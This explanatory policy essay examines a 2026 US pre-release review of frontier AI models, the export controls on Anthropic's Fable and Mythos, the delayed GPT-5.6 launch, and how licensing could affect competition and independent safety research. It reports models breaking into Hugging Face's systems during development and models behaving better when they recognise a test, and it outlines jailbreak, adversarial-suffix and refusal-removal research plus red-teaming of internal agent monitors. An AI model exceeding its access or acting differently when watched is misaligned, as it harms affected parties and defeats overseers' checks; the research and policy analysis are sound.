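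The order's official text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review. It would work as follows:

1. A developer asks whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of the model's cyber abilities.
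2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners."
3. The developer and officials choose those partners together. Partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public could wait longer than that. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

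Nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." This disclaimer applies only to that section, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### Export controls on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners.

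On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that barred it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a license. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The ban applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

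This was a full license requirement, and it was new. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. For years, the department had also advised companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner," and the think tank CNAS (2026) writes that the department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the method led Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one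 of them. Every other model Anthropic tested, including its older and less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

The controls ended in two stages. On June 26 Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos again, and on June 30 he withdrew the license requirement for both models. Fable returned to the public on July 1, after 19 days. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

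Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on procedures for future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick kept the option to restore the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI came under federal review before Anthropic's review had ended. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

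Altman said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on June 26. The company began a limited preview that day instead. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, Altman told staff that the administration would approve customers case by case. The article adds that the criteria were unclear.

On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). The public release followed on July 9, 13 days later than planned. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with officials including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Fortune (2026).

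The table uses Roodman and Bye's estimates to show how much the price of a capability might fall during waits of this length. The faster rate is for newly reached levels of performance, so it may fit a leading lab's newest model better.

| Wait | Days | Price decline at 13-fold a year | Price decline at 75-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 preview | 13 | 9% | 14% |
| Fable 5 shutdown | 19 | 12% | 20% |
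| Longest review under the signed order | 30 | 19% | 30% |
| Longest review under the May draft | 90 | 47% | 66% |

These are rough estimates of what a delay could cost, not measured losses. OpenAI made some sales during the preview, and both companies kept selling older models.

### A framework that few companies have seen

The White House announced on August 3 that it had met its August 1 deadline for the framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. On August 4, officials presented the framework to a group of companies and made clear that they did not plan to publish it.

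What outsiders know comes mainly from anonymous sources. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* reports these features:

- It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition.
- It excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release.
- During the review of up to 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed records of who uses it, and employees have limited access.
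- Officials from several agencies conduct the review, without a single office in charge.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. This makes the tests more realistic, because the model tested is almost the one customers will use. It also makes delay more likely, since a company has less work left to do while it waits. *Certified Safe* proposed starting the review during training to avoid the delay.

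The limit on employees could also hinder a lab's own work. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, interprets it as a limit on the developer's own staff. If that is right, a lab that uses its newest model to write code and do research would lose some of that help for up to a month.

The list of trusted partners is also secret. According to a CNBC report summarized by Constantin (2026) in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, by mid-July the government was already approving which organizations could use Mythos through Glasswing and OpenAI's models through a similar program, Daybreak. The labs had previously made those choices. The White House said participation was voluntary.

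### The Super Intelligence Force

Pressure to publish the framework grew after OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework and the legal reasoning behind it. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown about it, including which models it covers and whether it lets companies share them with foreign governments.

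By then Trump had created a new body, the Super Intelligence Force, which he announced on October 4 after meeting the leaders of the largest American AI companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). That is a wider group than the one officials invited to see the framework in August.

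The Super Intelligence Force had started work by October 16, with a 120-day deadline that would fall around mid-February 2027. It told labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Reporting incidents would not delay a release, but the force could also recommend stricter rules or replace the August framework.

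### Why critics call it de facto licensing

Critics on the left and right both describe the federal review as a licensing system in practice. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration's steps together created such a system, though no single step did. The administration now influences the standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The think tank regards the controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other lab. On the right, Thierer, of the R Street Institute, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime."

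Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, came close to confirming the threat at a House hearing in July. His bureau runs export controls. When a Democratic lawmaker asked whether the government could make the next lab come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order (S&P Global, 2026).

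The administration's main answer is that participation is voluntary, as the order's disclaimer implies. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also described its own case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But in its announcement, OpenAI called the preview a short-term step toward a wider release and said such a process should not become the default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them.

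The GPT-5.6 preview was legally voluntary, since no law required OpenAI to wait, but it was also de facto licensing. OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose two products overnight, and it waited until officials approved the launch.

The framework is voluntary on paper, but it is unclear whether it is voluntary in practice. Google shared a cybersecurity model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, with the government before announcing it in July, but outsiders do not know how many companies have used the framework since August or how long their reviews took. The clearest test would come if a company refused a review and released its model anyway. If officials did nothing, the framework would look voluntary in practice. A Congressional Research Service analysis, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), raises the opposite concern, that a voluntary system leaves gaps when a major developer declines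 to take part.

### How smaller developers could lose

On September 9, a group of 28 organizations asked Trump to publish the framework. They ranged from the consumer group Public Citizen to the free-market Americans for Prosperity. They wrote in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could influence market structure, "enable regulatory capture," and entrench those companies' models. They accepted that the government might have to keep parts of it secret.

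Some evidence suggests that access was unequal. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that three leading labs commented on the draft, while companies that officials did not invite to the August meeting remained "in the dark" about the draft's contents. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of their conversations.

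The exclusion was partial. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that "a variety of smaller companies" attended the August meeting alongside Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. A White House official also said the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the three labs. None of these accounts lists the attendees, and a company smaller than Microsoft can still be very large.

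Learning the rules early can prevent a delayed launch. Suppose two developers plan to release similar models in December. The first learns in August that a reviewer will want a secure computing environment with records of every use, and builds one during training. The second learns this in November and needs six weeks to build it. Even if the review takes the same time for both, the second developer launches six weeks later. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, also treats the secrecy as a benefit to the largest companies.

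The labs that commented are also shaping the standards that may follow. By the end of June, Anthropic had worked with officials for about ten weeks on the approach behind the executive order. After the controls ended, it began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. It invited other developers to join. It also promised the government dedicated staff, computing power for tests and early access to its safeguards. It said rules based on this work should apply equally to all frontier developers.

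Applying such rules equally to all developers would burden Anthropic less than a newcomer, because Anthropic already follows them. The standards may also be good. A shared way to measure jailbreaks might have prevented or at least shortened the June dispute.

Customers could add to the effect. According to Nolan, some people in the industry fear that leaving open models out of the framework will push buyers toward closed models that look "government-approved." After GDPR took effect, websites showed a similar preference for well-known vendors. However, reviewed models receive no certificate, and buyers often cannot tell which models officials have reviewed. The fear is plausible, but no sales figures support it so far.

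Small businesses that use AI face a more immediate problem than those that develop it. According to Reddie (2026), major American companies and government agencies were the first to benefit when Lutnick reopened access to Mythos on June 26. A security software startup without Mythos would have trouble competing with a large company that has it. Anthropic had limited Mythos to chosen partners before the government stepped in, so the startup might have lacked access anyway. The executive order does tell officials to help small institutions such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

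The June controls also affected customers who had no part in the dispute. Legion LegalTech, which used Fable and had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Mayer Brown warns that the department's reasoning could apply to any company that offers AI products through the cloud, especially tools that find software weaknesses. Many such companies are much smaller than Anthropic and could not spend weeks negotiating with a cabinet secretary.

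### Why the leaders may carry most of the burden

For now, the evidence against the burden argument is at least as strong as the evidence for it. Officials interrupted sales by Anthropic and OpenAI, and no small developer is known to have faced a similar order. The biggest companies had influence over the rules and were still the first hurt by them. Anthropic's long cooperation with the government did not protect it, so familiarity with officials helped less than it has helped drug companies at the FDA.

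Less advanced developers also appear to be outside the framework, according to Axios. Their exclusion from the August meeting may only mean that officials did not expect to review their models, in which case these developers had less need to know the rules.

The review may even help developers who trail the leader. Suppose a developer is 180 days behind and does not have to wait for a review. If the leader's model spends 30 days in government review and another 13 with trusted partners, as in the GPT-5.6 preview, its public release is delayed by 43 days. The gap between the two products shrinks by about a quarter, to 137 days. Developers of open models would get the same advantage however capable their models were, because the framework excludes open models.

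A follower could lose this advantage just as it became a serious competitor, because its closed model would need the same review once it counted as state-of-the-art. Nobody outside the process knows where that threshold is. A follower can ask the government whether its model is covered, but the tests are classified, so the answer is hard to predict before paying for training.

The order's focus on cyber abilities could also bring a small company under review unexpectedly. A startup might train a specialized model that finds software flaws as well as a leading lab's general model. The reported framework does not define "state-of-the-art," so it is unclear whether officials would apply the term to the startup's model.

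The leading developers seem to bear the review's direct costs, while those just behind them face the uncertainty it creates. Universities and most startups are too far from the frontier to be affected much, except as customers.

### No measured effect on competition

Nobody appears to have measured the effect of the 2026 review on investment, market shares or the number of developers. The only clear effects on release dates are the 13-day delay of GPT-5.6 and the 19-day loss of Fable. Neither company seems to have published figures for lost sales. Two cases are also too few to show what happens in a typical review.

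Fable's shutdown would be a good event to study because Anthropic lost one leading product without warning, kept its other models on sale, and got the product back on a known date. A researcher with daily usage records could see whether customers moved to Anthropic's older models, to OpenAI and Google, or to smaller and open-source developers. If most went to the other large labs, a restriction on one leader would do little for small competitors. The study would not capture slower effects, such as investors declining to fund startups because the rules are unclear.

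Uncertainty probably contributed to the fall in European startup investment after GDPR, and a secret framework may similarly reduce investment in American startups that hope to reach the frontier. But investors may also have welcomed rules that slowed only the leaders.

### Official discretion and a published license

An ordinary licensing law lets a company find out in advance what it must do. The 2026 review differs in several ways from licensing systems such as the one for drugs.

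| | Drug approval by the FDA | Federal review of AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which products need it | Every new drug | Closed models that meet undefined conditions |
| What officials look for | Evidence of safety and effectiveness from trials | Results of classified tests, shared with developers "as appropriate" |
| How long it takes | A target of six to ten months | Up to 30 days before release to partners, with no reported limit on the partner stage |
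| Who decides | One agency | The NSA on coverage, and officials from several agencies on the review |
| What a company can do after a refusal | Do more work and apply again | No known procedure, and the order creates no right to sue |

Commerce also imposed the export controls on Anthropic privately, through an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a company that it needs a license. Commerce has often sent such letters to chip companies about exports to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Kessler told the House hearing that the letter did not go through an interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export license applications, but they do not have to approve the letter that creates the license requirement.

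Such discretion makes favoritism hard to rule out. In February the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and some observers suspected that the June letter was part of the same conflict. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it worries that secret rules could let a president hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested, without outsiders knowing why.

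In June, officials shut down Anthropic's models but only asked OpenAI for a limited launch. This could suggest unequal treatment, but Anthropic's models were already on sale and OpenAI's was not, so a request was enough to limit OpenAI's launch. Kessler said the decision followed the government's own assessment of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call," after a lawmaker asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Published reasons would let outsiders judge these explanations, but the department gave none in its letter.

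Even without political favoritism, a review can hurt small developers when its outcome depends on negotiation, because the companies with the most access and the most to offer the government will usually do best. Altman could discuss GPT-5.6 with two cabinet secretaries, and Anthropic could assign staff to work with officials for weeks. A published standard does not remove that advantage, but it gives newcomers criteria they can rely on without meeting officials.

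Officials have reasons to keep some of the process secret, since a public test of hacking ability could help attackers, and developers might train their models to score just below the threshold. Officials can also act faster when they do not have to write a rule first. Anthropic regained full permission in 18 days, while the securities dealer Genesis waited about 33 months for a BitLicense under published rules. Kessler told lawmakers that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

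The government could publish most of the procedure, including deadlines, the conditions for joining the trusted partners, the office responsible and the appeal process, while keeping the test questions classified. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department could also publish a formal export control that defines which technical abilities concern it, so every developer would know when to expect a restriction.

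Anthropic wants Congress to go further. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." The Center for American Progress would give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. In *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londono (2026) makes a related libertarian complaint, that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits.

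For a small developer, the right to appeal may matter less than a clear test and a firm deadline, because a startup with one product may not outlast a lawsuit. A rule that let the startup release its model if officials missed the deadline would protect it better. American drug law had such a rule between 1938 and 1962.

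## Open-weight models and independent safety research

Licensing could also affect people who study AI models without selling them. Guha and colleagues argue that it would impede useful safety research, but that depends on what a researcher needs from a model and which activities require a license.

### What researchers need

Universities, government institutes, small companies and individuals study AI risks, and several nonprofits specialize in this work. METR measures what AI agents can do without help, Apollo Research looks for models that secretly work against their developers, and Transluce studies behavior such as deception.

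In the simplest studies, a researcher sends questions to a finished model through the developer's interface and records the answers. This is enough to find out whether the model will explain how to commit a crime, but the developer can change the model halfway through the study or close the researcher's account.

Many other studies need the weights. With them, a researcher can follow and alter the model's internal calculations, retrain the model, and keep an exact copy so that others can repeat the experiment. Some companies sell a fine-tuning service, which lets researchers retrain a model but doesn't show them what changes inside it.

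The most expensive studies involve training models from scratch. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The finished models resisted 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them the subject. The experiment required new models because the data has to be filtered before training.

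### Research that used open weights

In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used the weights of small open models to calculate strings of characters that made the models answer harmful requests. Some of these strings also worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, whose weights were secret, so research on open models helped expose a weakness in closed ones.

Other discoveries began with a closed model. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers about unrelated subjects. They needed only OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Edward Turner and colleagues then reproduced the effect in open-weight models, including one with only half a billion parameters, which let researchers look inside the models for the cause.

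The evaluations listed in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* give a rough idea of what open weights add for a well-connected evaluator. Of the 15 evaluations, which METR did between March 2023 and September 2026, 12 were in partnership with the developer. The other three, all from the first half of 2025, had no company involvement. They covered models from DeepSeek and from Alibaba's Qwen family, and both companies publish weights.

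Nobody appears to have counted how many safety papers depend on open weights. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, reports that developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Qwen and 140,000 of Meta's Llama. These figures are a poor measure of safety research, because most people who adapt a model are not studying its safety.

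### How four kinds of license would affect research

| License required to | Studies using queries | Studies using weights | Studies that train models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train above 10²⁶ operations | Little effect | Little direct effect | Stops only unlicensed training at that scale |
| Publish weights | No effect on closed models | Stops work on models that officials refuse, delays work on the rest | No effect until a group wants to publish its model |
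| Hold or run a covered model | Little effect if the developer runs the model | Stops unlicensed work | Stops unlicensed work on covered models |
| Release a model after government review | Delay | Delay, if the review includes open models | No effect on models that stay in the laboratory |

A license for large training runs would interfere least with independent safety research. A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on about 550 billion tokens, which took about 2.3 × 10²² operations. A licensing threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall more than 4,000-fold to cover such a model. The bigger danger for researchers is that the license could lead companies to train fewer large open models, which would leave researchers with less to study.

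Requiring a license to publish weights would leave researchers with only the models they had already downloaded. Those would remain useful for basic questions but would fall further behind the models that people actually use. The requirement could also block safety researchers' own releases. Some of them deliberately train a model to lie or misbehave, then publish it so that others can test ways of detecting the fault. Such a model would be refused a license if licensing depended only on whether a model was safe.

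A license to hold or run a model would affect research most, because it would apply to anyone with a copy. AI Frontiers warns that some proposals in Congress would make it a crime even to download an open model. A bill that Senator Hawley introduced in January 2025 would have banned imports of AI technology developed in China. Under a broad reading, the bill would have barred METR from downloading the DeepSeek models it evaluated that year.

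American rules on dangerous microbes are a comparable case that researchers have studied. After the anthrax letters of 2001, new laws required laboratories to register before keeping certain pathogens and required their staff to pass a federal background check. In 2010 Beatrice Dias and colleagues compared anthrax and Ebola research from before and after the laws. More scientists entered the field, and the work did not concentrate in a few institutions. But each million dollars of federal research money produced only between a fifth and a half as many papers as before. Funding also rose sharply after the attacks, so the rules may not explain the whole drop.

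Licensing could burden AI researchers more than it burdened microbiologists, because microbiologists already worked in controlled laboratories, while a graduate student can study a small open model on a rented computer.

A government review before release mostly delays researchers, some more than others. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 on June 26, 2026, the day the limited preview began, while researchers without early access had to wait 13 days for the public release. The export controls on Anthropic were more disruptive because any outside study of Fable 5 had to stop for 19 days. Work on open models continued, and the federal framework that followed does not cover them.

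### Company access before 2026

Researchers who study closed models depend on the developer's permission, with or without a licensing law. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) reviewed how OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection treated outside researchers. The Mozilla Foundation supported the review.

The companies decided which researchers to admit, so they could favor research that matched their priorities or threatened their business less. Running many queries was expensive, although some companies offered discounts. Researchers who tested a model for harmful behavior could lose their accounts for breaking the terms of service, and few companies offered an adequate way to appeal. Researchers often could not study the model as it was before safety training, or separate the model's behavior from the effects of its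 filters. Unannounced changes to models made experiments hard to repeat. The leading developers also kept their training data private.

A few organizations had better access. OpenAI had let outside evaluators test early versions of its models since GPT-4. The company reported, in answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), that METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British AI safety institutes had tested its o3 model before release.

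Even those tests could miss important risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do damage inside the company before anyone outside sees the finished version. In July, for example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during development. A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test, and an outsider cannot see whether the company's own monitoring works.

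### The agreements of autumn 2026

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic began in October with METR, and OpenAI signed agreements in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table shows three of these arrangements, using details from sources including EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

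| Evaluator | Company | Team or duration | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people | Anthropic can remove confidential information |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information and must confirm some claims |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |

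Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. But the company can still withhold much of the evidence, as the first major assessment under the agreement showed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers which ones depended on missing evidence.

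That is more freedom than an ordinary contractor has, but it is not full independence. Outside experts cannot check METR's reasoning if they cannot see the evidence, so they have to rely on its judgment.

OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI had to approve the staff Transluce sent, and it decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce is allowed to report what OpenAI refused, and the board's safety committee will receive Transluce's findings in full. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot.

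Apollo Research faces a different restriction. It can publish important information from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm a claim, and OpenAI cannot have a finding removed just because it is unfavorable, according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the program but concludes that it does not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes it as much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

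Close access to AI companies' internal systems has produced results that no outsider could have obtained from model weights or queries. In March, one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Later in the year, a METR employee and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and also made new findings, according to METR.

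Few researchers can work this way. The companies choose their partners, and an evaluator needs enough money to work without pay and enough security to protect trade secrets. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face and others. But its other evaluators get less access than METR and narrower rights to publish. A university group with no agreement still depends on the public interface or on open weights.

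The agreements are also voluntary and mostly short. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by researchers at the think tank GovAI and several partner institutions, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months. A licensing law could require such assessments. If a company had to admit qualified evaluators to keep its license, licensing would increase one kind of safety research, contrary to the critics' prediction.

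### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

In July 2026 the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, alarmed Silicon Valley because it came close to the best American models. According to news reports that month, cited by PPC Land, parts of the Trump administration were considering restrictions on Chinese models, including a ban on their use by American companies.

On July 24, a group of companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter against restrictions on open-weight models. Microsoft says more than 270 companies and organizations eventually signed. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined within days, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier lab that declined.

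Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the letter accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". The letter's main safety argument was that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. It added that many teams can find and fix faults in an open model, and that a few closed models could become single points of failure. It also defended distillation as a common technique and asked the government to use targeted legal measures against unlawful copying.

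Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on July 27 that the company had "never advocated" a ban on open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei proposed tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation and, in Anthropic's words, "requiring safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed". The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that Anthropic regards open models without dangerous capabilities as a public good.

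Both sides had money at stake. Critics accused Anthropic of protecting its sales of closed models. But Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft rents out computers to run them, so both companies gain when open models spread.

The testing requirement would amount to a license to publish weights if officials could forbid publication after a failed test. If the developer only had to disclose the result, it could still publish. The investor David Sacks called Amodei's plan a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driver's licenses. Kahn (2026) answers that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

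AI Frontiers had suggested a lighter rule a year earlier. The rule would require developers of frontier models to get an outside evaluation, share the findings with a government institute and record their reasons for releasing a model, but officials could not stop the release.

### Legal objections

Requiring a license to publish weights might violate the First Amendment. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, needed an export license to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the source code was speech and that the license requirement unlawfully restrained it. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so the question never reached the Supreme Court.

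Model weights are harder to defend as protected speech than source code, because programmers read and discuss code, but nobody can read billions of numbers as an argument. A court might therefore treat weights as a working product and allow more regulation, especially if the government could show a specific danger.

A presidential ban on Chinese models would face a legal obstacle, because the emergency powers law behind most American sanctions does not let a president restrict imports of "informational materials". Federal judges relied on that limit when they blocked Trump's 2020 measures against TikTok. Congress has more power, and in January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld its law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market.

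AI Frontiers also raises a practical objection. A closed developer can comply with a license by monitoring its customers and blocking misuse. An open developer has no control over what people do with the weights, so a rule that makes it responsible for all later uses may leave it no way to comply. Such a rule would discourage developers from publishing weights even if it never mentioned open models.

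### Why publishing weights is different

The strongest argument for restricting open-weight models is that nobody can undo their publication. When officials worried about Fable 5, Anthropic turned it off, trained a new filter and brought it back. If Anthropic had published the weights, copies would have kept running on other people's computers without the filter.

Safeguards on an open model also offer little protection against a determined user. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that in each of 13 open chat models, a single pattern of internal activity largely controlled whether the model refused a request. Removing that pattern made the models answer harmful questions. This was useful safety research, but it also gave users an easy way to turn off a safeguard. AI Frontiers, which opposes restrictions, accepts that people can sometimes remove refusals with "trivial ease" and that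 a dangerous release may be impossible to withdraw.

Suppose that misuse of a new model would cause $10 million of damage a day. If the developer can shut the model down after 19 days, the damage totals $190 million. If the weights are public and defenders need two years to fix the underlying problem, the damage reaches $7.3 billion. Even a small chance of releasing a model this harmful could justify a few weeks of testing before publication.

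How long defenders need depends on the threat. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw in days, and an open model may help find it. Amodei worries that biology could be much worse, because a capable model might quickly help someone make a pandemic virus, while a defense would take years even in the best case. The letter's argument that defenders need equally capable models is much weaker for biology, because making and distributing a vaccine takes time even with a better model.

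AI Frontiers argued in August 2025 that the best models gave criminals negligible advantages. That claim is out of date for hacking, because Mythos can find and exploit software flaws and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. This strengthens the case for testing powerful models before publishing their weights.

If a foreign lab soon published an equally capable model, an American license would only delay the danger. Kimi K3 suggests that the gap between American and foreign releases may be short. In the example above, the license would prevent only about $900 million in damage if a comparable Chinese model came out three months later. Defenders could use those three months to prepare, but American researchers would lose three months of work on the model.

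O'Brien and colleagues' work points to filtering the training data as another way to reduce the danger. Restoring the dangerous knowledge to a filtered model is much harder than removing a model's refusals. But their models could still use dangerous information supplied in a question, so filtering would not stop a user who already had the right documents.

### Exemptions for researchers

Legislators could exempt research from licensing requirements. The EU's AI Act exempts models that a developer makes solely for scientific research, while China's rules and New York's RAISE Act exempt some university work. None of these exemptions has been seriously tested on frontier models, which universities cannot afford to train.

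A research exemption from licensing that covered only universities would exclude METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do much of the safety research on the most advanced models. Exempting research no matter who does it would include them, but a company could then describe commercial training as research. A regulator could reduce that risk by exempting only models that stay inside an approved laboratory, but researchers elsewhere would then be unable to download the weights to check the results.

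### Legal protection for testing

A safe harbor protects researchers from lawsuits or account bans if they follow certain rules. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed one for AI testing in March 2024, and Harrington and Vermeulen recommended the same after finding that companies' existing promises might not remove researchers' legal fears. Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security researchers for hacking, but the policy does not prevent companies from suing them or closing their accounts.

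Attempts to extend such protection to AI have had limited success. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused to exempt researchers who test generative AI from a copyright rule against bypassing digital locks. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found that none of the ten frontier AI bills it examined included a safe harbor for security researchers who use AI. One Michigan bill would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks "assisted by a foundation model". A developer might respond by blocking anyone who appears to be looking for software flaws, including people who want to fix them.

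A safe harbor needs rules about what researchers do with their findings. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce reports security flaws to the developer before publishing them, but keeps more freedom to publish most problems with a model's behavior. A law could protect researchers who follow a similar policy. This would place little burden on developers, but it would not give anyone access to weights that a license kept private.

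### Supervised access and public computing

A government could also require companies to give access to researchers chosen by an independent body. The EU's Digital Services Act already does something similar for large online platforms by letting researchers request data to study certain risks. Two European groups, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, used it to ask Microsoft for information about its Copilot assistant. Harrington and Vermeulen recommend an independently run access program so that AI developers no longer decide who may study their models.

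Such a program could preserve much of the research that a ban on publishing weights would stop. Researchers could examine and modify a model on secure computers without keeping a copy. They would still have to get approval and wait their turn, which would discourage quick, speculative experiments. The embedded evaluators have shown that supervised work can find serious flaws, but nobody has yet tried it with thousands of researchers.

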